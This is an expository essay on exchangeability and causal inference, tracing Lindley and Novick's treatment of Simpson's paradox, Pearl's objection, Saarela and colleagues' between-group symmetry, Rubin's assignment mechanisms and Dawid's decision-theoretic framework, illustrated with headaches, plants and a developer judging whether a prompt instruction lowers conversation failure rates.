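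Lindley and Novick apply the same numbers to plants. Treated and untreated patients become white and black varieties, recovery becomes a high yield, and men and women become tall and short plants. The white variety does better overall, with 50% of plants giving a high yield against 40% for the black, but it does worse among both tall and short plants. Lindley and Novick recommend planting the white variety, because variety affects height and a farmer who plants white seed gets the mixture of tall and short plants that it produces. They therefore judge a new plant exchangeable with the old ones in yield and height together, given variety, so the overall rates apply directly to it.

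Lindley and Novick argue that this doesn't violate Leonard Savage's principle that someone who prefers one act whether or not an event occurs should also prefer it when uncertain about the event. The principle may seem to favor black for plants of unknown height, since black seems preferable for both tall and short plants. They reply that it doesn't apply, because once a plant is known to be tall, somebody has already chosen its variety. The data also can't be used to determine how white plants would yield if a farmer made them grow tall.

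Lindley and Novick noticed that the word "result" in the two readings had introduced the idea of a cause. They did not develop that idea, partly to save space but mainly because the concept "does not seem to be well-defined". They still recommended causality in their conclusion as a useful guide to judging exchangeability, and the order of events in time as a guide to causality. They also conceded that recording sex might not be enough, since dividing patients into rural and urban could reverse the comparison again within each sex.

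Their view of random assignment follows from the same approach. The important judgement is that nothing else that affects recovery is connected with the treatment. A coin toss isn't strictly necessary for that judgement, and a careful experimenter could assign treatments deliberately. But most other people will also believe that a random mechanism is unconnected with such factors, which is a substantial advantage when the person who assigned the treatment also hopes that it works.

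### Pearl's objection

The computer scientist Judea Pearl disputed this account in *Causality*, first published in 2000. In *Simpson's Paradox* (2011), an extract from the book, Pearl accepts both of Lindley and Novick's verdicts but denies that exchangeability explains them. The same table leads to opposite decisions in the two stories, so no feature of the joint distribution of the records can determine which decision is right. The stories differ in the direction of causation, since sex may influence treatment in one and variety influences height in the other. On Pearl's reading, Lindley and Novick reached their conclusions by informal reasoning about causes and then expressed them as judgements of exchangeability.

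Pearl writes $\Pr(Y \mid do(z))$ for the probability of an outcome when somebody sets the treatment to $z$, and $\Pr(Y \mid z)$ for its probability among units observed to have received $z$. Models A and B both have a 20% probability of failure given treatment, but if someone imposes the treatment, the probability is 20% in A and 30% in B. The 80 patients or their doctors chose their treatments, whereas someone will impose the new patient's treatment. Pearl therefore holds that even a patient drawn at random from the original 80 need not be exchangeable with that group if the treatment is then imposed.

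Lindley and Novick justified using one value of $q$ by saying that the unknown sex doesn't affect the decision to treat, so sex and treatment are independent for the new patient. Pearl observes that an unknown consequence of the treatment doesn't affect the decision either. Applied to the plants, the same argument would set the probability of a tall plant at one half for both varieties. The chance of a high yield would then be 40% for white and 50% for black, which is the wrong ranking. The argument needs the assumption that treatment doesn't change sex, which can't be expressed using ordinary conditional probabilities for the observed records.

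The argument fails even if we restrict it to variables that come before treatment. Suppose anxious patients are more likely both to phone the hospital before treatment and to ask for the drug, while severely ill patients are more likely to phone and less likely to recover. Anxiety doesn't affect recovery, and severity doesn't affect who gets the drug. The overall comparison is then correct, but comparing only patients who phoned creates a bias. Those who phoned without being anxious probably did so because they were very ill, and they are also less likely to have the drug. The doctor should therefore ignore the phone call, even though it comes before treatment, as sex does.

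Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, uses the back-door criterion to cover all these cases. The criterion applies to a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A single covariate is suitable for adjustment if the treatment doesn't affect it and if holding it fixed blocks every non-causal path to the outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. Sex meets this criterion in the medical story, but height and the phone call don't. Pearl considers the paradox resolved. Dong, Cai and Zhao, in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, disagree, arguing that confounding can't explain every instance of the reversal, but their objection doesn't change Pearl's advice about the doctor and the farmer.

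The objection shows that the records lack the information needed to choose between the readings, but probability theory can still express the choice. A developer could add to each conversation's record a variable for who decided on the instruction, the staff or the developer. The failure rate among conversations treated on the developer's decision is then an ordinary conditional probability. All past records have "staff" in that column, so the data can't be used to estimate this rate without an assumption connecting the developer's decisions to the staff's. Saarela and colleagues argue that de Finetti's exchangeability is a sufficient basis for causal inference without the $do$ notation or potential outcomes, and Ferreira's *Causality from the Point of View of Statistics* (2019) likewise offers a basis in entirely conventional mathematics. But Saarela and colleagues also need an assumption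 beyond within-group exchangeability. They add that Lindley and Novick never attempted the comprehensive framework for causal reasoning that Pearl found missing.

### Lindley's response

Lindley published a review of *Causality* in 2002 under the title "Seeing and doing", the distinction at the centre of Pearl's book. Their disagreement is clearer in the letters Lindley had sent Pearl two years earlier, when Lindley was defending the position, set out in *The philosophy of statistics* (Lindley, 2000), that statistical inference rests on probability alone. In one letter on Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2000), a blog about Pearl's work, Lindley asked what causation could add to a decision tree, since a decision-maker needs only probabilities and a measure of how good each outcome is. Lindley allowed that causation might enter when people use data to assess those probabilities. The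 1981 paper had relied on exchangeability for that step, and Lindley thought it reasonable that Pearl's concept could conveniently replace exchangeability there.

This is a considerable concession, because assessing probabilities from data was the paper's whole subject. According to Pearl, Lindley later regretted having chosen exchangeability.

In another letter, Lindley put a harder question to Pearl. He pointed out that one can rewrite a system of causal equations with its variables in a different order and keep the same joint distribution, although the two systems then give different answers about what happens when someone controls a variable. He asked, "How do I decide which set is correct?" This is the same problem as with models A and B, but here it is an objection to causal models. Drawing an arrow from sex to treatment makes an assumption explicit, and one can use the back-door criterion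 to derive what follows, but the diagram is as much a judgement as exchangeability was. In *On causality and decision trees (cont.)*, Lindley (2000) accepted much of Pearl's reply but still doubted that causality completely settles how to assess the probabilities. He added that exchangeability doesn't either.

Pearl replied to that letter that people who reason only by conditioning on what they observe would never hurry to work, since hurrying is evidence of having overslept. Beliefs about what happens when someone acts are therefore distinct from beliefs about what one observes, but Pearl added that the two must still cohere, for instance through the inequality $\Pr(y \mid do(z)) \geq \Pr(y, z)$. For the conversations, 10% of all records are treated failures and 40% are treated passes, so if the developer added the instruction everywhere, between 10% and 60% of conversations would fail.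 By the same reasoning, between 20% and 70% would fail if the developer dropped it everywhere. The records therefore limit the instruction's effect on the failure rate to between a reduction of 60 percentage points and an increase of 40.

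## Exchangeability between treated and untreated units

A developer can't decide whether to keep the instruction from bounds of −60 and +40 points. A more precise answer requires an assumption about how treated and untreated conversations compare, which Saarela and colleagues state as a symmetry of the kind de Finetti studied. Suppose conversation $j$ has the instruction and conversation $k$ doesn't. They are exchangeable between groups if the developer's joint probabilities for the treated outcome and the untreated outcome would be the same had $k$ received the instruction and $j$ not.

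To write this down, Saarela and colleagues assume that every outcome follows a rule,

$$Y_i = f(Z_i, X_i, U_i),$$

where $U_i$ contains everything other than $Z_i$ and $X_i$ that affects the outcome. Luck is part of $U_i$, so $f$ itself involves no chance. To keep the formulas short, write $f_i(z)$ for $f(z, X_i, U_i)$. Then $f_k(1)$ is the outcome that $k$ would have with the instruction, even if $k$ didn't get it. Let $S$ stand for the actual assignment, $Z_j=1$ and $Z_k=0$. *Between-group exchangeability* then means that, for all outcomes $y$ and $y'$,

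$$\Pr(f_j(1)=y,\ f_k(0)=y' \mid S) = \Pr(f_k(1)=y,\ f_j(0)=y' \mid S).$$

The part after the bar is the same on both sides. It specifies which conversation the staff actually chose for the instruction, and it stays fixed when we swap the treatments between the conversations.

Model B, in which the staff favored easy conversations and the instruction did nothing, violates the condition. Given the staff's choices, $j$ fails with probability 20% and $k$ with probability 40%, whatever instruction they get. The probability that the treated conversation fails and the untreated one passes is therefore $0.2 \cdot 0.6 = 0.12$ under the original assignment, but $0.4 \cdot 0.8 = 0.32$ after the trade. In model A, where a coin toss decided the assignment, this probability is 0.12 both before and after the trade.

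It is easy to confuse this trade with two other swaps:

| Probability that the treated unit fails and the untreated one passes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| As assigned | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| After swapping the labels $j$ and $k$ | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| After swapping the outcomes but not the treatments | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| After trading the treatments | 0.12 | 0.32 |

Swapping labels moves each unit's treatment along with its outcome, so the probability doesn't change if the records are exchangeable. Swapping only the outcomes gives the probability that the untreated conversation fails and the treated one passes. The two models give the same values for the first three rows, which the developer can estimate from the records, and differ only in the last row, which can't be estimated from them.

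### Why random assignment guarantees the symmetry

Suppose that a coin toss decides who gets the instruction, so that the treatments are independent of every unit's $X$ and $U$. Suppose also that the pairs $(X_i, U_i)$ are exchangeable in de Finetti's sense. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\Pr(Y_j=y,\ Y_k=y' \mid S)
&= \Pr(f_j(1)=y,\ f_k(0)=y' \mid S) \\
&= \Pr(f_j(1)=y,\ f_k(0)=y') \\
&= \Pr(f_k(1)=y,\ f_j(0)=y') \\
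&= \Pr(f_k(1)=y,\ f_j(0)=y' \mid S).
\end{aligned}$$

The first equality applies the rule for $Y$. The second drops the assignments, because the coin tosses are independent of the conversations. The third swaps the labels of $(X_j, U_j)$ and $(X_k, U_k)$, which de Finetti exchangeability permits. The last puts the assignments back, again because of independence.

The proof needs both assumptions. Suppose a developer knows that $j$ is a hard conversation, with a 0.5 chance of passing, and $k$ an easy one, with a 0.9 chance, and tosses a fair coin to decide which gets an instruction that does nothing. If $j$ gets it, the probability that the treated conversation fails and the untreated one passes is $0.5 \cdot 0.9 = 0.45$. If $k$ gets it instead, that probability is $0.1 \cdot 0.5 = 0.05$. The two probabilities differ even though the coin is fair, because the developer does not regard the conversations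 as exchangeable.

The same argument works for a list of any length and any reshuffling of units among the treatments. Within-group exchangeability is the special case in which the reshuffling keeps every unit in its own treatment group. The condition requires the groups to be alike only in what affects the outcome, so the treated conversations could be mostly in French, as long as language makes no difference to failure.

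### From trading places to ignorability

If nobody tossed a coin, the developer has to assume the symmetry, and it helps to know what it implies about how the staff chose. In potential-outcome notation, $f_i(z)$ is $Y_i(z)$. Summing both sides of the condition over $y'$ removes the untreated outcome and leaves

$$\Pr(Y_j(1)=y \mid Z_j=1, Z_k=0) = \Pr(Y_k(1)=y \mid Z_j=1, Z_k=0).$$

Now assume that one conversation's treatment is uninformative about the other's outcome. Then $Z_k$ drops out on the left and $Z_j$ on the right. Since the units are exchangeable, $j$ given $Z_j = 1$ has the same probabilities as $k$ given $Z_k = 1$, so

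$$\Pr(Y_k(1)=y \mid Z_k=1) = \Pr(Y_j(1)=y \mid Z_j=1) = \Pr(Y_k(1)=y \mid Z_k=0).$$

The outcome that $k$ would have with the instruction has the same distribution whether or not $k$ gets the instruction, which means $Y(1) \perp Z$. The same steps give $Y(0) \perp Z$, and together these two conditions are ignorability without covariates.

Saarela and colleagues call the middle assumption "no interference between units". That name usually means that one unit's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, which the rule $f$ already ensures. The proof also needs $k$'s treatment to be uninformative about $j$. This could fail if the staff use the instruction more freely in risky weeks and the developer doesn't know what kind of week produced the data, because each added instruction then suggests that the other conversations are risky too. The problem doesn't arise once the long-run frequencies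 are known, since the units are independent given those frequencies by de Finetti's theorem.

### Matching on covariates

Saarela and colleagues illustrate the problem with HIV patients. Doctors are more likely to start antiretroviral therapy in patients with a low count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. If we learn that $j$ started therapy and $k$ didn't, we would expect $j$ to have had the lower count initially, so their later counts aren't exchangeable under a trade. In a simulation with the same structure and a treatment that had no effect, the outcome averaged 2.3 among the treated and 4.0 among the untreated. When treatment no longer depended on the baseline measurement, both averages were about 3.3.

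The remedy is to compare only units with the same covariates, and to require the symmetry only for them:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\Pr(f_j(1)=y,\ f_k(0)=y' \mid S,\ X_j=X_k=x) \\
&\quad = \Pr(f_k(1)=y,\ f_j(0)=y' \mid S,\ X_j=X_k=x).
\end{aligned}$$

If the baseline count captures the doctors' reasons for starting therapy, two patients with equal counts are exchangeable. To match conversations in the same way in model B, the developer would need to record which ones are hard. Swapping two hard conversations leaves the probability that the treated one fails and the untreated one passes at $0.5 \cdot 0.5 = 0.25$, and swapping two easy ones leaves it at $0.1 \cdot 0.9 = 0.09$. Repeating the previous proof for matched units gives $Y(z) \perp Z \mid X$.

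Saarela and colleagues describe matching as a way to weaken the exchangeability assumption, and it usually does. But exchangeability across all units doesn't guarantee exchangeability among matched units. In Pearl's example, it holds for patients in general but fails among those who phoned the hospital. Greenland and Robins agree that adjusting for a feature present before treatment can create confounding, though they suspect this rarely matters much in practice. Matching also requires positivity, because otherwise some units would have no partner.

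### The effect as a difference between predictions

De Finetti's approach treats inference as prediction, so Saarela and colleagues define the effect through forecasts for new units. They imagine a randomised trial, labelled $\mathcal{E}$, with the same kinds of units as the actual study. After an unlimited series of records $w_1, \dots, w_n$ from this trial, one forecasts the outcome of a further unit $j$ that gets the treatment and of another, $k$, that doesn't. The effect is the difference between the forecasts:

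$$\lim_{n \to \infty} E[Y_j \mid Z_j=1, w_1, \dots, w_n; \mathcal{E}] - \lim_{n \to \infty} E[Y_k \mid Z_k=0, w_1, \dots, w_n; \mathcal{E}].$$

Nobody has to run the trial. If the matched symmetry holds, units with treatment $z$ and covariates $x$ have the same distribution of outcomes in the actual records as they would in the trial. For yes-or-no outcomes, the cell rates $\phi_{zx}$ from de Finetti's theorem then have a causal meaning, and the effect is

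$$\sum_x (\phi_{1x} - \phi_{0x}) \Pr(X = x).$$

Ignorability yields the same formula in the potential-outcomes framework. The calculation is called *standardisation*, and Pearl calls it the back-door adjustment formula.

Suppose the developer in model B has recorded the difficulty of 400 conversations:

| | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 25 of 50 fail | 75 of 150 fail |
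| Easy | 15 of 150 fail | 5 of 50 fail |

The overall failure rates are 20% and 40%. With independent uniform priors for the four cells, the forecasts for a further hard conversation are $26/52$ and $76/152$, both 50%. For an easy one they are $16/152 = 10.5\%$ and $6/52 = 11.5\%$. Half of the conversations are hard, so the estimated effect is $\tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(-1.0) = -0.5$ percentage points. The true effect is zero. The half-point error comes from the prior, which pulls the forecast towards 50% more strongly in the smaller cell, and it would vanish as data accumulated.

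With many covariates, most cells would be too small for this method. An analyst has to pool data across cells with a statistical model, and if the model is wrong, the estimate can be wrong even though the symmetry holds.

### Rubin's separate assumption about assignment

The statistician Donald Rubin had combined exchangeable units with causal questions decades earlier. Rubin (1978), in *Bayesian Inference for Causal Effects*, treats the outcomes under the assignments that didn't happen as missing data, and infers effects by predicting them. Li, Ding and Mealli (2022), in *Bayesian Causal Inference*, give the modern form of this model. Given the model's parameters, the units are independent and identically distributed, and the probability for each one splits into three factors, for the covariates, the potential outcomes and the assignment:

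$$p_X(X_i) \times p_Y(Y_i(0), Y_i(1) \mid X_i) \times p_Z(Z_i \mid X_i, Y_i(0), Y_i(1)).$$

Exchangeability of the units justifies the i.i.d. structure but does not restrict the last factor, which describes how units get their treatments. Restricting it requires a separate assumption. In model A, the last factor is one half for every conversation. In model B, a conversation that would fail gets the instruction with probability $1/3$, and one that would pass gets it with probability $4/7$. Between-group exchangeability rules out model B. Saarela and colleagues say that Rubin used de Finetti's concept only to justify the i.i.d. model, and that as far as they know, nobody working in Rubin's framework had connected it with the assumption about assignment.

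In 1978, Rubin called an assignment mechanism "ignorable" if the chance of each assignment was a known function of recorded values, which could include outcomes already observed. The term usually has a narrower meaning now. Imbens and Rubin (2010), in a draft of their textbook on causal inference, reserve "unconfounded" for mechanisms that don't depend on the potential outcomes at all. In their example, a coin toss decides which of two units gets the treatment, and a third unit then gets whichever option worked better, with ties going to the treatment. This mechanism is ignorable in Rubin's 1978 sense because it uses only recorded values, but it isn't unconfounded because the third assignment depends on the first two units' outcomes.

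It also violates the symmetry between groups. Suppose each training run fails with probability 30%, independently of the other runs and of a useless intervention. The first run got the intervention, the second didn't, and the third did. The first run can't have failed while the second passed, because then the third wouldn't have received the intervention. Among the first two runs, the probability that the treated one fails and the untreated one passes is therefore zero under the actual assignment, but $0.21/0.79$, or about 27%, after they trade groups. A Bayesian can still leave the mechanism out of the analysis, because the third assignment gives no information beyond the two outcomes that determined it. The symmetry therefore corresponds to "unconfounded" and is stricter than Rubin's original "ignorable".

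A mechanism can be ignorable in the 1978 sense without being informative. If staff add the instruction to all the easy conversations and no others, and difficulty is recorded, the rule is ignorable. But no easy conversation goes untreated, so any estimate of the effect depends on prior opinions about what untreated easy conversations would be like. Rubin recommended classical randomised designs because they limit this dependence.

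Strong ignorability, which Paul Rosenbaum and Rubin introduced in 1983, requires positivity and independence between treatment and the pair $(Y(0), Y(1))$ given the covariates. Saarela and colleagues point out that independence from each potential outcome separately is enough for average effects. This weaker condition can hold even when treatment depends on the pair. Suppose there are four equally common types of conversation: those that fail either way, those that pass either way, those that pass only with the instruction and those that pass only without it. If the staff somehow add the instruction only where it makes no difference, then $Y(1)$ is a failure half the time in both groups, and so is $Y(0)$. Each is independent of treatment, although the pair isn't. The symmetry between groups still holds, because a trade involves only one outcome per conversation. Comparing the groups therefore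 gives the correct average effect, which is zero.

Rosenbaum and Rubin also showed that one can match on a single number, the *propensity score* $e(x) = \Pr(Z=1 \mid X=x)$. If treatment is unconfounded given the covariates, it is unconfounded given the score, so two conversations that differ in many recorded ways can still be treated as exchangeable if they had the same chance of getting the instruction. In most non-randomised studies, the analyst has to estimate the score from the data.

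### Chance imbalance and the stricter condition

In 1986, Greenland and Robins published a stricter condition, under which two groups are exchangeable if they would have the same outcomes whenever they had the same exposure. Suppose coin tosses happen to put 54 hard conversations among 100 treated ones and 46 among 100 untreated ones. Without the instruction, the first group would fail at a rate of 31.6% and the second at 28.4%. Under the 1986 definition, this 3.2-point difference is confounding. Saarela and colleagues consider the requirement unnecessarily strong for estimating average effects, because it rules out chance imbalance as well as biased assignment.

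The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they condition on different information. Before checking the conversations' difficulty, the developer can judge any treated conversation and any untreated one exchangeable under a trade. After seeing the 54 and the 46, the developer should think a treated conversation slightly more likely to be hard than an untreated one, so the symmetry fails. Greenland and Robins make this point in Bayesian terms: one loses exchangeability after observing an association between the treatment and a baseline risk factor. The symmetry still holds between conversations of the same difficulty, so on both views one should adjust for the imbalance, even in a randomised trial. For the same reason, an estimated propensity score can work better than the true one. The true score here is 50% for every conversation, so using it adjusts for nothing, while a score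 estimated from these data is 54% for hard conversations and 46% for easy ones.

The 1986 paper calls groups "partially exchangeable" if they would have the same outcomes under some exposures but not others, for instance without the treatment but not with it. That is enough to estimate the effect on the treated group, but it is unrelated to de Finetti's partial exchangeability. *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* (Greenland, Robins and Pearl, 1999) later presented the link between confounding and exchangeability to statisticians.

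In 2006, Hernán and Robins called the statement $Y(z) \perp Z \mid X$ "conditional exchangeability", which is the same condition as ignorability. Saarela and colleagues use the same name for their symmetry under a trade. The double usage continues in *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2025), which is mostly about de Finetti's concept but also calls exchangeability sufficient for estimating an average treatment effect. De Finetti's concept alone isn't sufficient, as models A and B show.

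### Are potential outcomes dispensable?

Saarela and colleagues claim that causal inference can do without "special constructs" such as potential outcomes. That claim is too strong for their argument, because they change the notation but still make statements about outcomes that nobody observed. Their condition refers to $f(1, X_k, U_k)$, the outcome that an untreated unit would have had with treatment. They acknowledge that $f$ is "essentially identical" to the potential-outcome construction, and in their closing discussion they describe the choice between causal models as largely a matter of taste and convention.

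A reviewer of their paper suggested a version that comes closer to the claim. It distinguishes the treatment $Z_i$ that someone chose for a unit from the treatment $\hat{Z}_i$ that the unit actually got. With $S$ now standing for the choice $Z_j=1$ and $Z_k=0$, the symmetry becomes

$$\Pr(Y_j=y,\ Y_k=y' \mid S,\ \hat{Z}_j=1, \hat{Z}_k=0) = \Pr(Y_j=y',\ Y_k=y \mid S,\ \hat{Z}_j=0, \hat{Z}_k=1).$$

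This version has no $f$ and allows the outcome to be partly random. A person could observe every quantity in it. For example, a developer could ask the staff to write down their choice for each conversation and then override some of the choices at random. Conversations that the staff would have left alone but that got the instruction anyway would fail 20% of the time under model A and 40% under model B. Saarela and colleagues leave it to further work to check whether their results carry over to this version.

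The suggestion shows that the potential-outcome notation is optional. But in ordinary records $Z_i$ and $\hat{Z}_i$ always agree, so the right-hand side describes cases that never occurred. In either notation, the symmetry adds a belief about those cases that doesn't follow from de Finetti exchangeability of the records.

### Weaker than ignorability, or the same?

For a single pair of units, the symmetry can be much weaker than a causal estimate needs. A developer might be sure that the instruction does nothing and that the staff are biased, but not know in which direction. The developer considers it equally likely that the staff add the instruction to 75% of the easy conversations and 25% of the hard ones, or the other way round. The probability that the treated conversation fails and the untreated one passes is then the average of 0.12 and 0.32, which is 0.22. A trade swaps the two values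 and leaves the average unchanged. The pair therefore satisfies the condition, but only because the developer doesn't know the direction of the bias, and the records will still show a spurious gap of 20 points one way or the other.

Longer lists expose the problem. Take two treated and two untreated conversations. The probability that both treated ones fail and both untreated ones pass is

$$\tfrac12(0.2^2 \cdot 0.6^2) + \tfrac12(0.4^2 \cdot 0.8^2) = 5.8\%.$$

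If one treated and one untreated conversation trade places, the probability drops to $0.2 \cdot 0.4 \cdot 0.6 \cdot 0.8 = 3.8\%$. So the developer can't believe that the symmetry holds for lists of every length while also believing that the staff are biased in an unknown direction. If it does hold for every length, one could replace half of a long series of treated conversations with untreated ones, give those the instruction, and leave every probability unchanged. This is possible only if the untreated conversations would fail as often with the instruction as the treated ones.

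In this extended form the symmetry is equivalent to ignorability. Given the long-run frequencies, the units are independent, and the condition for a pair becomes

$$\begin{aligned}
&\Pr(Y(1)=y \mid Z=1)\,\Pr(Y(0)=y' \mid Z=0) \\
&\quad = \Pr(Y(1)=y \mid Z=0)\,\Pr(Y(0)=y' \mid Z=1).
\end{aligned}$$

Ignorability makes the two sides equal. Conversely, if the two sides are equal, summing over $y'$ shows that $Y(1)$ is independent of $Z$, and summing over $y$ shows the same for $Y(0)$. The same argument holds within each covariate group. A developer who finds ignorability implausible therefore can't avoid it by assuming the symmetry instead.

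The symmetry gives the developer a more concrete way to argue about the assumption. They can compare a conversation that got the instruction with one that had the same covariates but didn't, and ask what they can learn about the two conversations from the staff's choice. If the staff added the instruction because the user seemed calm, and nobody recorded the user's mood, then the choice is evidence about how the conversation will go, and the two aren't exchangeable. They are exchangeable if the choice depended on which member of staff was on duty and the rota had nothing to do with the users.

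## When a decision-maker may apply the data to a new case

Even if treated and untreated units are exchangeable with each other, a decision-maker still has to connect the data to a new case before acting on them. Dawid (2021), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, builds an account of causal inference around that connection and thinks "assisted decision making" would be a better name for most of the field.

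The main example is a person with a headache who is deciding whether to take two aspirin tablets and has data on other people's headaches. They need two probability distributions for how long the headache will last: $P_1$ if they take the aspirin and $P_0$ if they don't. The action has no probability, because the person is free to choose it. If $P_1$ has a mean of three hours and $P_0$ a mean of four, and every extra hour is equally unpleasant, they should take the aspirin. The decision depends only on these two distributions, not on how the duration with aspirin is related to the duration without it.

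### Joining the treated or the untreated

The person could estimate $P_1$ from people who took aspirin if they judge that those people's outcomes are exchangeable with one another, and that their own outcome would be exchangeable with those outcomes if they took aspirin too. The first condition lets them use de Finetti's theorem to learn a long-run distribution from the treated group, and the second lets them use that distribution as their own $P_1$. They could estimate $P_0$ from the untreated group under the same two conditions. Dawid calls the four conditions together *post-treatment exchangeability*.

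Like any judgement of exchangeability, these judgements depend on what the person knows. They shouldn't judge the treated headaches exchangeable if they know which ones began in the evening and that evening headaches tend to last longer. The second condition can fail even if the first holds, for instance if the person's present headache is unusually severe. They could then use only data on severe headaches, or build a statistical model of how severity affects duration.

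There may also be more than one suitable group. The person could use their own past headaches instead of other people's, and might well get a different forecast. Dawid concludes that there is no objective $P_1$, because it depends partly on which series the person chooses for the new case.

In the lecture slides *Causal Inference Isn't What You Think It Is*, Dawid (2020) points out that the conditions for the two groups can hold together only if the groups were exchangeable with each other before treatment, because if the new person is like both groups, the groups must be like each other.

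### Exchangeability before treatment

The treated and untreated outcomes needn't be exchangeable with each other, since aspirin may work. Dawid therefore imagines treating everyone alike. *Pre-treatment exchangeability* holds if the person with the headache would judge all the outcomes, including their own, exchangeable were everyone to take aspirin, and would also do so were nobody to take it.

In real data, some people take aspirin and others don't. To get from the two uniform cases to a mixed one, Dawid assumes that the joint distribution of outcomes in any set of people depends only on the treatments those people receive. This is the Stable Unit-Treatment Distribution Assumption, or SUTDA. It is weaker than the assumption of no interference, under which one person's treatment can't change another person's actual outcome. Suppose patients take their tablets from one bottle in turn, and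 the tablets differ slightly in strength. Whether the first patient takes aspirin then determines which tablets the second patient gets, and so may change how long the second patient's headache lasts. The assumption of no interference therefore fails. But someone who can't tell the tablets apart would make the same forecast for the second patient either way, so SUTDA holds. SUTDA fails for vaccination, because each person's risk falls as other people get vaccinated.

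Pre-treatment exchangeability is *internal* if it covers only the people in the data, and *external* if it also covers the decision-maker. A trial might admit only men aged 25 to 49 with mild headaches. Even if it was well run, a 20-year-old woman with a severe headache may not be exchangeable with its participants. Similarly, a model's real users may differ from the cases in a developer's tests. The woman could still apply the difference between the trial's two groups to herself and expect aspirin to save her an hour too, but that requires a further modelling assumption. Dawid warns that arguments for external validity tend to be speculative and hard to support with evidence.

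### Intended and applied treatment

If researchers fixed two groups in advance and then gave aspirin to one, pre-treatment exchangeability and SUTDA would justify both predictions. In most records, though, patients or doctors decided who took aspirin, and their choices may contain information about the headaches. Dawid, like the reviewer of Saarela and colleagues' paper, therefore separates the intended treatment, $Z^*$, from the applied one, $Z$. The two agree in ordinary records, but one can still ask what would happen if someone took the tablets away from a patient who was about to swallow them.

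Suppose half of all headaches begin in the morning and last two hours on average, with or without aspirin. The other half begin in the evening and last six hours without aspirin and four with it. People intend to take aspirin for 75% of the evening headaches and 25% of the morning ones, and the records don't show the time of day. The average durations, in hours, are then:

| | Aspirin applied | Aspirin withheld |
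|---|---|---|
| Aspirin intended | 3.5 | 5 |
| No aspirin intended | 2.5 | 3 |
| All headaches | 3 | 4 |

The records contain only the values 3.5 and 3, because the other two cells would be observed only if someone had overruled the intended treatment. A naive comparison of these two values therefore makes aspirin look half an hour worse than nothing. The decision-maker needs the comparison in the bottom row, where aspirin is an hour better.

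Now suppose everyone gets aspirin. Before learning anyone's intended treatment, the decision-maker expects each headache to last three hours and judges them all exchangeable. Then they learn that one patient had chosen aspirin and another had not. The first patient's headache is now 75% likely to be an evening one and the second's only 25% likely, so the forecasts become 3.5 and 2.5 hours, although both patients get the same treatment. The two patients are no longer exchangeable with each other, so the decision-maker can't be exchangeable with both. For Dawid, confounding is this loss of exchangeability.

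It also accounts for Pearl's objection to Lindley and Novick about imposed treatments. If somebody gives aspirin to a randomly drawn patient, the headache will last three hours on average, compared with 3.5 hours for those who chose aspirin.

### When observational data can stand in for an experiment

Let $F$ indicate how the treatment comes about. If $F = 1$, someone imposes aspirin, and if $F = 0$, someone withholds it. If $F = \varnothing$, nobody interferes. The applied treatment $Z$ equals $F$ in the first two cases and the intended treatment $Z^*$ in the third. The records come from cases where $F = \varnothing$, but the decision-maker has to choose between $F = 1$ and $F = 0$.

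*Ignorability* now means that, when someone imposes or withholds the treatment, the intended treatment carries no information about the outcome:

$$Y \perp Z^* \mid F = z \quad \text{for } z = 0, 1.$$

The proof also needs an assumption that Dawid calls *distributional consistency*. Among people for whom treatment $z$ was intended, outcomes have the same distribution whether the plan simply goes ahead or someone imposes $z$. This could fail if being forced to take a tablet were stressful enough to prolong a headache. If both assumptions hold, and some people were intended for each treatment, then

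$$\begin{aligned}
p(y \mid Z = z,\ F = \varnothing) &= p(y \mid Z^* = z,\ F = z) \\
&= p(y \mid F = z).
\end{aligned}$$

The first equality is distributional consistency and the second is ignorability. Anyone can estimate the left-hand side from the records. Given external exchangeability, the right-hand side is the decision-maker's own $P_z$. Dawid writes the result as $Y \perp F \mid Z$, which means that once we know which treatment a person got, the distribution of their outcome doesn't depend on whether they chose it or someone imposed it. In the headache example the second equality fails because one side is 3.5 hours and the other is 3.

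By consistency, $F$ adds nothing to a forecast of $Y$ once we know $Z$ and $Z^*$. By ignorability, $Z^*$ adds nothing once we know $Z$ and $F$. Dawid warns that two such facts do not in general imply that $Z$ alone matters, so they are not enough for a shorter proof. For example, if two thermometers always agree, each is redundant for someone who has read the other, but someone who reads neither knows less about the temperature. The longer proof avoids this error by using how $F$ and $Z^*$ determine $Z$.

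### Why the records cannot test ignorability

To test ignorability for aspirin, one would compare people who got aspirin and were meant to with people who got it but weren't meant to. The records contain nobody in the second group. They also contain nobody who was meant to get aspirin but didn't, so the same test is impossible among people who went without it.

Ignorability is compatible with any records. For each treatment, we can assume that people intended for the other treatment would have had the same distribution of outcomes as those observed receiving it. In the table, this assumption puts 3.5 in both cells of the first column and 3 in both cells of the second. Ignorability then holds, the records are unchanged, and aspirin causes headaches to last half an hour longer. Dawid concludes that the case for ignorability has to rest on something other than the data, most convincingly on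 random assignment.

If the records do include the time of day, the intended treatment no longer matters within each group. Evening headaches last four hours with aspirin and six without. Dawid calls such a variable a *sufficient covariate*. It must make the intended treatment uninformative, and its distribution mustn't depend on which treatment someone applies. The decision-maker also has to know its value for the new case. If they have an evening headache, they should take the aspirin and can expect the headache to end two hours sooner, but aspirin would make no difference to a morning headache.

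The new case can come from a different mix of headaches than the data if it is exchangeable with past headaches from the same time of day. For example, someone who gets 80% of their headaches in the evening can expect an average of $0.8 \cdot 4 + 0.2 \cdot 2 = 3.6$ hours if they always take aspirin and $0.8 \cdot 6 + 0.2 \cdot 2 = 5.2$ hours if they never do.

### The match with potential outcomes

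Dawid uses no potential outcomes, but most statements about them have a counterpart in this framework:

| Potential outcomes | Dawid's framework |
|---|---|
| Distribution of $Y(z)$ | Distribution of $Y$ given $F = z$ |
| Consistency, $Y = Y(Z)$ | Distributional consistency |
| $Y(z) \perp Z$ | $Y \perp Z^* \mid F = z$ |
| Joint distribution of $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$ | None |

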